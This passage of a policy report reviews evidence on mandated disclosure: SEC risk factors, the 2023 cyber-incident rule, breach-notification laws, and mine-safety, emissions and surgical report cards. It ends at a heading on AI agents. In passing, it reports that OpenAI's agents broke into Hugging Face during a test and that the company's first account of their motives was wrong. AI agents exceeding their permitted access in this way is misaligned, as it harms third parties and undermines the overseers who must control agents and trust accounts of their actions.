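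The same lawyers have good reasons not to single out any risk. If a company ranks data breaches tenth on its list and then suffers one, shareholders can argue that its managers knew the risk belonged at the top. One commenter warned the SEC about this kind of liability in 2020, when the agency was considering whether to require a ranking. Details can also weaken a company's position in negotiations. If Northfield Freight learned that its customer would have to pay $4 million a year more to replace it, it could use that figure to seek better terms in a new contract.

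The *Macquarie* decision should have somewhat reduced the fear of lawsuits over omissions. But it left the 1933 Act's liability for registration statements in place, and many companies fill in the risk section of a registration statement by referring to their annual report. Making this easier was one of the SEC's aims in 2005. A risk missing from the annual report can therefore also be missing from the registration statement, where liability is stricter.

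Habit adds to the problem. *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* describes companies that hesitate to delete old disclosures or that include something only because a competitor did. Atkins called the result a "disclosure death spiral" and told an audience of corporate governance professionals that the SEC could not force companies to use the freedom it gave them.

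### Atkins's proposals

In his February speech, Atkins suggested two reforms, depending on what the section is for. If it is meant to inform investors, the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that most companies share, such as new laws, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters. Each company would refer to the list and describe only its own particular risks. If the section is meant to protect companies from lawsuits, the SEC could instead declare that a company does not commit fraud by failing to warn about the effects of well-publicized events that are likely to hit most companies.

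Bloomberg Government reported that investors have objected to both ideas. The California pension fund CalPERS agreed that boilerplate written out of fear of lawsuits does not help investors, but it opposed a general list that would replace companies' own disclosures. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil fund, argued that when companies share a risk, the most useful information is how exposed each one is and what it plans to do about it. For example, a war might close one manufacturer's only port and leave its competitor unharmed. The New York City Comptroller's Office defended the threat of lawsuits, arguing that liability makes disclosures more reliable.

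Both proposals would probably make the sections somewhat shorter. Companies that use the "General Risk Factors" heading put only about five risks under it, so a shared list that replaced those would leave most of the text in place. Protection from lawsuits addresses the cause and seems the better idea, but it would cover only events that affect most companies, and it would give a company no reason to make its remaining warnings more specific. A third idea, which Atkins discussed in July, would let companies omit any required item that is immaterial to them. That would change little here, because the risk-factor rule already covers only material risks.

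The SEC's May 2026 proposal on filer categories would let many companies omit risk factors altogether. The law firm memo *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) reports that the companies eligible for this and other relief make up about 81% of filers but 6.5% of the total value of shares held by outside investors. Some very large companies would also qualify, because the full requirements would apply only after a company had reported to the SEC for five years. Under the proposal as written, Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, could leave risk factors out of its annual reports until late 2031. The SEC had not adopted the proposal when the memo appeared on September 1. The agency's November 2026 proposal to amend Regulation S-K, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would leave the risk-factor rule unchanged.

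### Asking developers to "describe the risks"

If a law required developers to describe the risks of their agents, a developer might write, "Our agents may take actions that users did not intend, which could harm users, third parties or our reputation." This is true of every developer. OpenAI could have published it in June 2026 and again, unchanged, in August, even though its agents had broken into Hugging Face in between.

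A private developer would face less pressure to write boilerplate because it has no public shareholders to sue it. But anyone harmed by an agent might sue, and the developer would want to be able to reply that it had warned them. Listing everything that could conceivably go wrong would still be an easy way to protect itself.

The studies give some support to an open-ended rule, since riskier companies wrote more about their risks. But that pattern is an average over thousands of filings. Only a handful of companies build the most capable agents, and a customer choosing between two of them cannot learn much from seeing that one wrote nine pages of warnings and the other wrote seven. With so few companies, the content of the warnings matters much more than their length.

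A limit on the number of risks disclosed would force developers to choose which ones to include, and some companies suggested a page limit to the SEC for the same reason. A limit on risks would work only if the law also protected a developer that chose in good faith and turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, the developer would pick the broadest risks it could find and fit the rest under them. Even with that protection, the limit could lead a developer to omit a danger it had underestimated.

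The rule should also require developers to mark what has changed since their last report. This would take very little work, and *Lazy Prices* suggests that changes are the most informative part of a risk section and the part that readers miss. Developers might respond by changing their reports as little as possible, so the rule should require facts as well as risks, like the trucking firm's share and the end date of its contract in the specific warning. A developer that has to list the actions its agents can take without approval must update the list when it removes an approval step, but it could leave "our agents may take unintended actions" unchanged because that would still be true.

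## Did the SEC's cyber-incident rule bring faster and better reports?

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Since then, investors have learned of incidents sooner and know where to look for them. But companies' first reports have become shorter and less specific, and most omit how the incident hurt the business. The rule also requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk, but investors have shown little interest in these descriptions.

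### The four-day clock

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K covers unauthorized events that endanger a company's information systems or the data in them. Those systems include ones the company uses but does not own, such as a supplier's cloud servers. An attack that endangered only someone else's computers would not count, even if it came from the company's own. A "series of related" events can count as one incident, but SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) objects that the rule does not say whether events are related because they share an attacker, a method or a period of time. In that letter, a securities industry group and four banking associations asked the SEC to repeal both parts of the rule.

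After discovering an incident, a company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material under the ordinary test, but the rule sets no number of days for this decision. If the company decides the incident is material, it must file within four business days of that decision, as National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Current and Annual Cybersecurity Disclosures* explains. If it decides the incident is immaterial, it files nothing.

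Suppose a retailer discovers an intruder in its customer database on Monday, June 1, 2026. Its engineers and lawyers work out what the intruder took, and on Wednesday, June 10, its executives decide that the incident is material. The report is due on Tuesday, June 16, eleven business days after the discovery. If the executives had decided on June 1, the report would have been due on Friday, June 5.

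The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material or reasonably likely material impact on the company. If the retailer does not yet know how many customers lost data, it can file without the number. Once it finds out, say on June 22, it has another four business days to file an amendment.

*Lessons Learned* (2025), a review of the rule's first year by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the SEC acknowledged most companies would be unable to judge materiality on the day they discover an incident. Starting the clock when a company decides an incident is material also avoids having to choose which of several warnings made the company "aware", a problem in OpenAI's case. But it lets the company control when the deadline starts. OpenAI's on-call staff advised on June 27 that the test did not need to stop, and under a rule like Item 1.05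 that advice would not have started a deadline. The main check on a slow decision is the requirement to make it without "unreasonable delay". By May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 report, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

A company can postpone its report only if the US Attorney General finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company must contact the FBI or another federal agency promptly after deciding that the incident is material, and the government must then decide on the request within the same four days. SIFMA and its co-signers call this process too narrow and too complex and note that most state breach-notification laws give law enforcement more room to delay a notice. Companies rarely use the exception, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide by a firm that sells data on SEC filings.

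### "Material" incidents with no material impact

Larger companies had to comply from December 18, 2023, and smaller ones from June 15, 2024. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) found that 11 companies had reported incidents under Item 1.05 by March 28, 2024, and that nine of them did not identify any material impact. Eight filed within four business days of detecting the incident, according to *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2024). The four-day deadline starts only when a company judges an incident material, so these eight used none of the extra time the rule allows for that judgment. The banking groups say companies reported before finishing the analysis because they feared the SEC would second-guess them.

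On May 21, 2024, the director of the SEC division that reviews company reports objected to these filings and asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. The director said companies should report other incidents under Item 8.01, the voluntary item for other events. If a company later decides that such an incident is material, it should file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that decision. If an incident is so serious that a company knows it is material before it knows the impact, the company should file under Item 1.05 straight away and add the impact in an amendment.

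Over the next two months the staff sent 14 letters questioning Item 1.05 reports, including one to AT&T. The company had reported that hackers stole call and text records for nearly all its customers, and that it had not yet determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. The staff asked why AT&T had used Item 1.05 without having determined this. AT&T argued that an incident can be material without having any material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed.

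The staff had the better argument. If the theft of nearly every customer's records would matter to investors, it would be because of what it might lead to, such as lawsuits, fines or lost customers. AT&T could have named those consequences without putting a figure on them.

Companies followed the staff's advice. Debevoise counted 17 companies using Item 1.05 before the May statement and nine in the rest of 2024, while the number using Item 8.01 rose from six to 28. The Item 1.05 reports also became more informative. Only two of the first 17 companies identified a material impact in their first report, compared with five of the next nine. The numbers are small, but one would expect this change once companies stopped using Item 1.05 for incidents they considered minor.

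The change made cyber-incident reports harder to find. Item 1.05 covers only cyber incidents, so a simple search finds every report filed under it. Companies also use Item 8.01 for any other news they choose to publish. In March 2026, for example, the medical device maker Stryker reported an incident under Item 8.01 and said it had not yet determined whether a material impact was likely. The next day it described the disruption to its operations under a third heading, Item 7.01. According to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, no Item 1.05 report followed, so anyone who searched only that item would have missed the incident.

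### How many companies have reported

Published counts of these filings differ, partly because some count reports and others count companies. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) counts 54 Item 1.05 reports from 36 companies in the SEC's database up to November 12, 2025. Of those companies, 21 had filed once, 12 had filed twice and three had filed three times. Block treated every filing as a separate incident, but many of the repeats were probably amendments, because 15 companies in this dataset filed more than once and Debevoise had already found 13 companies that amended their reports by February 2025.

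Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, found 15 companies that had used Item 1.05 since April 2024 in its *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*. Adding the first 11 gives 26 for the first year, the same total as Debevoise's.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise | To March 28, 2024 | Companies | 11 | – |
| Debevoise | To the end of 2024 | Companies | 26 | 34 |
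| Greenberg Traurig | From April 2024 | Companies | 15 | 26 |
| Block | To November 12, 2025 | Filings | 54 | – |
| Block | To November 12, 2025 | Companies | 36 | – |
| ComplianceHub.Wiki, on Debevoise's tracker | To May 21, 2026 | Companies | 29 | 50 |

The last two rows conflict. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports 29 companies from the May 2026 update of Debevoise's tracker, seven fewer than Block found six months earlier. Amendments cannot explain the gap, because both figures count companies rather than filings. Block's number seems more reliable because it comes directly from the SEC's database, while ComplianceHub.Wiki reports the tracker's figure second-hand and does not explain which companies the tracker leaves out. Block's total also implies about ten new companies in 2025, after roughly 26 in the first year, which is consistent with SIFMA's statement that Item 1.05 filings more than halved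 in 2025.

Even the higher count is small. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) examined the annual cyber disclosures that 3,440 companies made in 2024. If those were all the companies subject to the rule, about 1% of them would have used Item 1.05 in nearly two years. A count of filings cannot show whether material incidents are rare or companies seldom judge an incident to be material. Few voluntary reports lead to a mandatory one, since only five companies in the May 2026 update had used both items.

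### Faster first reports with less in them

Debevoise's first-year review found a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an incident and reporting it under Item 1.05. The mean was 7.9 days because some companies took much longer. Both figures exclude the time an intruder spent inside the system before anyone noticed, as well as every incident that a company judged immaterial.

*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, gives better evidence that the rule itself sped up disclosure, because it compares disclosures from before and after the rule. It also compares 8-Ks with other channels, since laws written mainly for consumers already required companies to disclose many breaches. Companies disclosed incidents sooner after discovery in 8-Ks than through those other channels. They were more likely to file an 8-K after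 the rule, so the public learned of breaches far more quickly.

The same thesis found that companies' first 8-Ks about an incident became shorter and less specific after the rule. They were also more likely to discuss whether the incident was material and to have a follow-up. In effect, companies now publish a brief early report and fill in some of the gaps later.

First reports could be incomplete or wrong. Of the 26 companies in Debevoise's figures, 20 reported that intruders had reached or taken data. Only six of those 20 described the kind of data in their first report, and another nine did so in an amendment. One company first blamed a foreign state, then corrected this to a criminal group. OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motives similarly turned out to be wrong.

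Amendments do not always fill the gaps either. In December 2023, the clothing company V.F. Corporation filed a report saying it did not yet know the full impact of an attack. The SEC's staff asked it to describe all material impacts and suggested that it consider effects on its reputation and vendor relationships. V.F. amended the report two weeks later with more about the incident, but disclosed no additional material impacts. However, Greenberg Traurig found that recent reports, particularly those under Item 1.05, gave more detail about affected systems and stolen data than those filed right after the rule took effect.

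Several reviews seem to conflict on what share of reports describe a material impact. The law firm Paul Hastings put it below 10%, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). BreachRx, which sells incident-management software, found specific details of the impact in 16.9% of 8-Ks about cyber incidents, according to Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024). In Debevoise's review, nine of the 26 companies that used Item 1.05 (35%) identified a material impact, two of them only in amendments.

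Much of the difference probably comes from the voluntary reports. Debevoise counted 26 companies under Item 1.05 and 34 under Item 8.01 in roughly the same period. Three companies used both, for a total of 57. If none of the companies that used only Item 8.01 described a material impact, the share falls to nine in 57, or 16%, close to BreachRx's figure.

A low share is therefore partly harmless, because a company that volunteers news of a minor incident has no material impact to describe. The 17 companies that used Item 1.05 but never identified a material impact are harder to excuse, although at least 13 of them filed before SEC staff explained what the item was for.

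### What share prices show

Block also measured the change in share prices from the close on the day before each report to the close five trading days after it. Across the 54 filings, prices fell an average of 3.07%. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Technology companies did no worse than others.

Block's method is crude. It does not subtract overall market movements, so a bad week for all shares would look like a reaction to the filings. It also counts amendments as new incidents, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The average fall was 2.41 times its standard error (a measure of how far an average might stray by chance). If there were only one independent observation for each of the 36 companies, with the same average and spread, the ratio would be about 1.97. A fall that large would still be unlikely to arise by chance,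 but the evidence would be weaker.

Another weakness of the comparison by size is that Block used each company's market value at the time of the study, not at the time of the report, so a company that had since lost value was more likely to count as small. But one week's fall would push few companies below $2 billion, and the gap between the groups is wide, so the difference is probably real even if its size is uncertain. A difference is also to be expected, because the same loss is more likely to be material to a smaller company.

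The Washington thesis found that the market responded more strongly to 8-Ks than to other breach disclosures, even after controlling for the severity of the incident. It suggests that 8-Ks contain better information, are easier for investors to process, or both. Because the first reports became less specific after the rule, the likelier reasons seem to be that 8-Ks are easier to process and usually arrive first. The thesis compares disclosure channels, so it does not show that the rule made any particular report more useful, but it does suggest that investors benefited when more companies used the channel that investors watch.

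### The annual description of cyber risk management

The 2023 rule also added Item 106 to Regulation S-K. Companies respond to it in Item 1C of the 10-K, where they must describe how they assess, identify and manage material cyber risks, what role management plays in this work, and how the board oversees it.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen used software to measure the length, repetition and specificity of the 3,440 sections from 2024. Quality varied considerably. Larger companies, companies with better auditors and those more exposed to lawsuits or cyber risk wrote differently from the rest, and peers also influenced companies. But these factors together explained only a moderate part of the variation. Neither past cyber incidents nor known weaknesses in IT controls made a difference to these measures. The sections contained new material, so companies had not just moved text from their risk factors.

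Haapamäki and Sihvonen found minimal investor interest in the new sections. They looked at share prices around the filings, what analysts and executives discussed on earnings calls, and how often people downloaded the reports. Share prices are a weak test because an annual report contains so much else that one section would rarely move them. The earnings calls are better evidence, since analysts could have asked about anything they found in Item 1C.

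The banking groups report that companies now describe similar frameworks, reporting lines and committees, partly because they copy their peers. The groups have a reason to stress this because they want the item repealed, but it fits the academic finding about peers. They also argue that these descriptions give attackers a "roadmap", which is less convincing because an attacker can learn little about a company from text that would suit almost any other. Their concern is more convincing for the parts that identify the officers responsible for security, whom a criminal could impersonate.

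### Calls to repeal the rule

SIFMA and its co-signers asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 in May 2025 and extended the request to Item 106 in April 2026. They argue that a mandatory item is unnecessary because companies now report most incidents under Item 8.01. But Item 8.01 was available before 2023, and the Washington thesis found that companies were less likely to file an 8-K then. The mandatory item probably prompts some of the voluntary reports, because a company that files early under Item 8.01 can point to a public record if the SEC later questions its timing.

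The groups also report that criminals have threatened to tell the SEC about an attack unless the victim pays. Any duty to report creates this kind of leverage, but a company can end it by filing. The groups' objection to the timing is stronger, because four business days may not be enough to contain an attack, and publication can alert the attacker or attract others while the weakness is still open. They would prefer that companies report confidentially to government agencies until the weakness is fixed. Banks already face at least ten such federal requirements.

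If the SEC keeps the rule, the groups want it to cover only incidents that cause actual harm. This would exclude near misses that only jeopardize systems or data, which the current definition includes but which are rarely material anyway. The groups also want explicit legal protection for companies' early statements about an incident's scope and impact. This could make companies more willing to include details in a first report, but it would also weaken investors' legal remedies if those details were careless.

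The SEC has not granted these requests. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported that the agency had not rolled back the incident rule. Companies were still filing under it that summer. River Financial filed an Item 1.05 report on June 25 and amended it three times in five weeks. Amgen filed under the same item in July, after someone gained access to files that included patients' health information.

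The SEC has treated its 2024 climate disclosure rules very differently from the cyber rule. On May 29 it proposed to rescind them entirely, as Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported, although they had never taken effect. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026) lists the exemptions in the agency's May proposal on filer categories, and neither of the cyber items is among them. In November 2026 the SEC took up executive and director pay.

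Both cyber items remain in force in December 2026, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed repealing either. Item 106 looks more likely to be cut back. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. The SEC's agenda also included a broader proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices", listed for October 2026 in Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026), which could easily include a shorter Item 106.

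## Did disclosure change what companies do?

The studies of risk factors and cyber reports mostly measured what investors learned. Other studies measured conduct by counting identity thefts, mining injuries or tons of carbon dioxide before and after a rule took effect. The harm fell by about 5% to 15% in several cases. In others, it did not fall, or the people under scrutiny improved their records without doing better work.

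### Why a notice may change little

Disclosure usually works through readers, who have to notice the information, understand it and act on it. Some readers drop out at each step. Suppose a retailer with $1 billion in yearly sales announces a data breach. A fifth of its customers read the notice, half of those understand the risk, and a quarter of those switch to another store. The retailer loses 2.5% of its customers, or about $25 million in sales if they stay away for a year. If it expects one such breach every ten years, the average loss is $2.5 million in sales a year, which may be less than the cost of better security.

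Disclosure can have a larger effect when managers overestimate the reaction or fear embarrassment, because they may act before anyone reads the notice. The effect can also be larger when the notice reaches a powerful reader, such as a regulator or a large investor, who can matter more than thousands of customers.

Customers often do nothing when they are told of a breach. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) reported that after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered. In a government survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored a breach notice. The retailer TJ Maxx put the cost of a breach involving over 47 million customer records at $178 million, but a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%.

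Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for lost sales at Home Depot, where hackers stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They reasoned that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere else to shop. Using one bank's debit card data for 20 weeks around the news of the breach, they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with 114 that were farther away. They found no evidence of a fall in sales.

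Hydari and colleagues concluded that breach laws may be ineffective, but their sales estimate is too imprecise to support this, since it is compatible with a drop of 15%. Their estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely, but the study could still have missed a loss of 2.5%, as in the example above. They also describe earlier research on a retailer with several sales channels, only one of which suffered a breach. Customers spent less in that channel and moved to the others, so the retailer kept some of their business.

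### Breach-notification laws

California's breach-notification law dates from 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws require organizations to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal data. States passed them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti studied the effect of state data breach disclosure laws on identity theft, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. By the end of that period, 45 states had such a law. After controlling for lasting differences between states, nationwide trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, and found that stricter laws worked no better than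 weaker ones.

The complaints covered all identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. Romanosky and colleagues cite an estimate that company breaches caused up to 35% of known cases. If the laws prevented only thefts caused by breaches, they must have prevented at least 17% of those to reduce the total by 6.1%. That is a large effect for notices that so many people ignored, which suggests that either companies improved their security or the 6.1% estimate is too high.

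In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but the effect disappeared when they extended the data to 2019. Neither the number of breaches nor the number of stolen records fell. The early benefit may have faded as people got used to the notices. It may also have become harder to detect, since few states without a law remained for comparison.

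But Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, compared companies and found significantly fewer breaches after the laws. Breaches are hard to count because notification laws lead companies to report some they would otherwise have kept secret. The extra reports could hide a real fall in Vaaler and Greenwood's data, but they cannot easily explain the fall that Kim and colleagues found. Comparisons between states are also less clear because the laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is. An Alabama company with customers in California had to follow California's law 15 years before Alabama passed its own.

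The studies agree more about how companies organized themselves. Kim and colleagues found that companies covered by the laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialized in information technology and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that companies became more likely to invest more in cybersecurity and to have a cybersecurity officer. Shareholders also began to treat these companies as less risky, though the change was smaller for companies that had acted before the law. Lenders reacted the other way and charged companies higher rates, according to *Data breach laws drive up private debt costs*, a University of Western Australia research summary. The increase was smaller for companies with strong security, which gave companies a financial reason to improve it.

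The law's requirements also seem to matter. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had followed a similar trend before the change. Kesari estimated the effect of each provision separately, so the percentages below cannot be added together.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
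| Basic duty to notify affected people | −5.6% |
| Notice to the state attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notices | −9.3% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Coverage of encrypted data, if the thief can decrypt it | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

Kesari's method cannot show why a provision worked. But the result for regulators makes sense, because an attorney general has the staff to understand a notice and the power to act on it. The rise in the last row may mean that people who received notices about harmless breaches learned to ignore notices about serious ones. It could also mean that people who received more notices reported more thefts, though Kesari saw little evidence for that. The figure for deadlines is less reliable than most of the others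 because the comparison states matched less well before the law.

### Research budgets and board meetings

Companies may cut other spending to pay for their response to a disclosed breach. Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 355 listed US companies that made 928 breach disclosures from 2004 to 2024. Research and development spending, which averaged eleven cents per dollar of sales, fell by about three cents in the years after a disclosure. For a company with $1 billion in sales, that would be about $30 million a year.

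The study does not show that disclosure caused the cut. All the breaches in its data were public, so it cannot separate the effect of disclosing a breach from the effect of having one. Some of the estimates are hard to believe. High-tech companies supposedly cut research spending by a further 13 cents per dollar of sales, which is more than the average company in the sample spent on research in total. The study also does not show whether the money went to security.

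Evidence on the SEC's 2023 cyber rule comes mostly from interviews. *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on conversations with over a dozen security chiefs, lawyers, officials and others in the rule's first year. They agreed that the rule had improved compliance and drawn boards' attention to cybersecurity. Three lawyers said more companies were hiring experts to lead their boards through hours-long simulated attacks. One security chief had used the rule to get a bigger budget, higher pay and liability insurance. But CSIS found no evidence yet that the rule had led companies in general to invest more in security. One security chief complained that staff had spent significant time answering auditors' questions about even minor security notices.

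Experts interviewed for Haapamäki and Sihvonen's study of annual cyber disclosures also saw the main benefit inside companies, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity*. The rule made companies write down who was responsible for what, which could help during an attack, when staff need to quickly find the person who can shut down a server. But most people in these interviews work in a field that such rules make more important, and neither set of interviews shows that attacks did less damage.

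Investors may care about security but learn little from general descriptions of it. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* examined 1,933 companies from 2006 to 2018, when disclosing security investments was largely voluntary. Companies that disclosed them could raise money more cheaply. The benefit was greatest when the text was not boilerplate, when more analysts followed the company, and when the company had invested more in security. Because companies choose what to volunteer, the study used SEC staff letters to companies as a source of outside pressure to disclose, which makes the result more convincing than a simple comparison would be.

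### Mines, carbon emissions and fracking

Disclosure had a larger measured effect on mine safety. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies that report to the SEC to include their US mines' safety records in their annual and quarterly reports. The records cover health and safety violations, orders and citations, penalties, legal actions and deaths (SEC, *Mine Safety Disclosure*, 2011). Companies must report them separately for each mine (Posner, *SEC Adopts Final Rules Regarding Mining Safety Disclosure Required Under Dodd-Frank*, 2011). They must also file an 8-K when inspectors issue an "imminent danger" order.

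The federal mine regulator already published almost all of this information. The law mainly put it where investors would see it. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. After the law, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines (Chicago Booth, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*). The study covered 151 SEC-registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection (Woody, *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*), so a mine would not look safer just because inspectors visited it less.

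Investors reacted as companies had feared. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they reported an imminent danger order. For a company worth $5 billion, that is about $20 million. Output per worker also fell slightly, as you would expect if mines were taking more precautions and not just keeping better records.

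The main rival explanation is that a disaster, rather than the law, made listed mine owners more careful. In April 2010, three months before the law passed, an explosion at a listed company's coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Christensen and colleagues considered other causes of this kind and concluded that wider awareness of the safety records was more likely.

Studies of greenhouse gas reporting found similar effects. In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies to state their emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared these companies with others in Europe. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% more, with no significant change in their gross margins. As with the mines, plant-level data were already public, here through the EU's carbon market.

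The United States has required thousands of industrial plants to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions since 2010. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that plants cut emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Measuring emissions without publishing them had no such effect. Tomar attributes the cuts to managers being able to compare their plants with competitors' and wanting to improve before Congress could pass stricter laws.

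Many US states made drilling companies disclose their fracking wells and the chemicals they pump into them. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023) measured salts that fracking leaves in rivers and streams in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, and found that concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after the rules took effect. Companies spilled less, used fewer hazardous chemicals and polluted less per unit of output, apparently because local residents and campaigners put pressure on them. This evidence is especially useful because the salt readings came from the water, so a company cannot lower them by changing how it fills in a form. Mine injury figures, by contrast, are reported by the mine operators themselves.

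### Restaurants and surgeons

For years, restaurant grade cards were the most famous success of disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the A, B or C grade from their last hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose, diners began to favor cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

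*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data, and the apparent effect of grading on illness did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and would have fallen without the cards. Ho and colleagues also applied the same method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

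The rise in inspection scores doesn't by itself show that kitchens improved. An inspector deciding between 89 and 90 points is also deciding between a B and an A, and may give the higher score to avoid an argument with the owner.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and surgeon, and this changed behavior for the worse. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% risk of dying, and ten very sick patients, who each have a 20% risk. The surgeon's expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest patients, the rate falls to 2%, although nobody has received better care.

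Both states adjusted the figures for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon can notice things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with those elsewhere. After the report cards came out, surgeons operated on healthier patients. More patients reached hospitals suited to them, but overall costs rose and sicker patients did worse. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

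Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that mandated disclosure rarely works. For it to succeed, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read, understand and use it. In practice, people skip most disclosures, and each new one competes with the others for their attention. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks like action and costs the government little. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't think shorter or clearer forms would solve the problem, because many of the decisions themselves are complicated.

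The criticism is mainly about disclosure meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar choices, such as taking out a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. The breach notices that people ignored are a good example. Much of the criticism doesn't apply to the mining and emissions rules, because their readers included investors, regulators and rival managers, who compare such figures as part of their jobs. But professionals can also have too much to read. A September 2023 report by the Department of Homeland Security, which CSIS cites, listed 52 federal cyber-incident reporting requirements in effect or proposed.

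### Do numbers work better than descriptions?

| What was disclosed | Form | Who could act on it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches, under state laws | Notice of each event | Customers, regulators, lenders | Identity theft down 6.1% up to 2009, but no effect up to 2019; more security staff; studies disagree about the number of breaches |
| Cyber risk management, under the SEC rule | Narrative | Investors, boards | More board attention; no evidence yet of more security investment |
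| Mine safety records | Numbers for each mine | Investors, managers | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% |
| UK companies' emissions | Number | Investors, managers | Emissions down about 8% |
| US plants' emissions | Number for each plant | Competitors, lawmakers | Emissions down 7.9% |
| Fracking wells and chemicals | List for each well | Residents, campaigners | Salt in water down 9–14%, fewer spills |
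| Restaurant hygiene | Letter grade | Diners | Higher inspection scores; no reliable fall in illness |
| Deaths after heart surgery | Rate | Patients, their doctors | Surgeons chose healthier patients; sicker patients did worse |

Companies changed their behavior more when they had to publish comparable records of a specific harm than when they had to describe their processes. But the table has only one clear example of a process description, and researchers had only a year or two to observe its effects. The examples also differ in more than the form of disclosure. Mines already had inspectors who could fine them, and plants in Europe already paid for their emissions. None of these studies compared companies that had to publish numbers with companies that had to describe the same risk, which would test the effect of form more directly.

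Disclosure also changed behavior for the worse. The mines and the surgeons differed in how easily someone could improve the reported number without reducing the harm. A surgeon can choose patients more easily than a mine owner can choose which tunnels an inspector sees. Independent measurement, as with the salt in the rivers, helps because it makes the number harder to manipulate.

### What this means for AI agents

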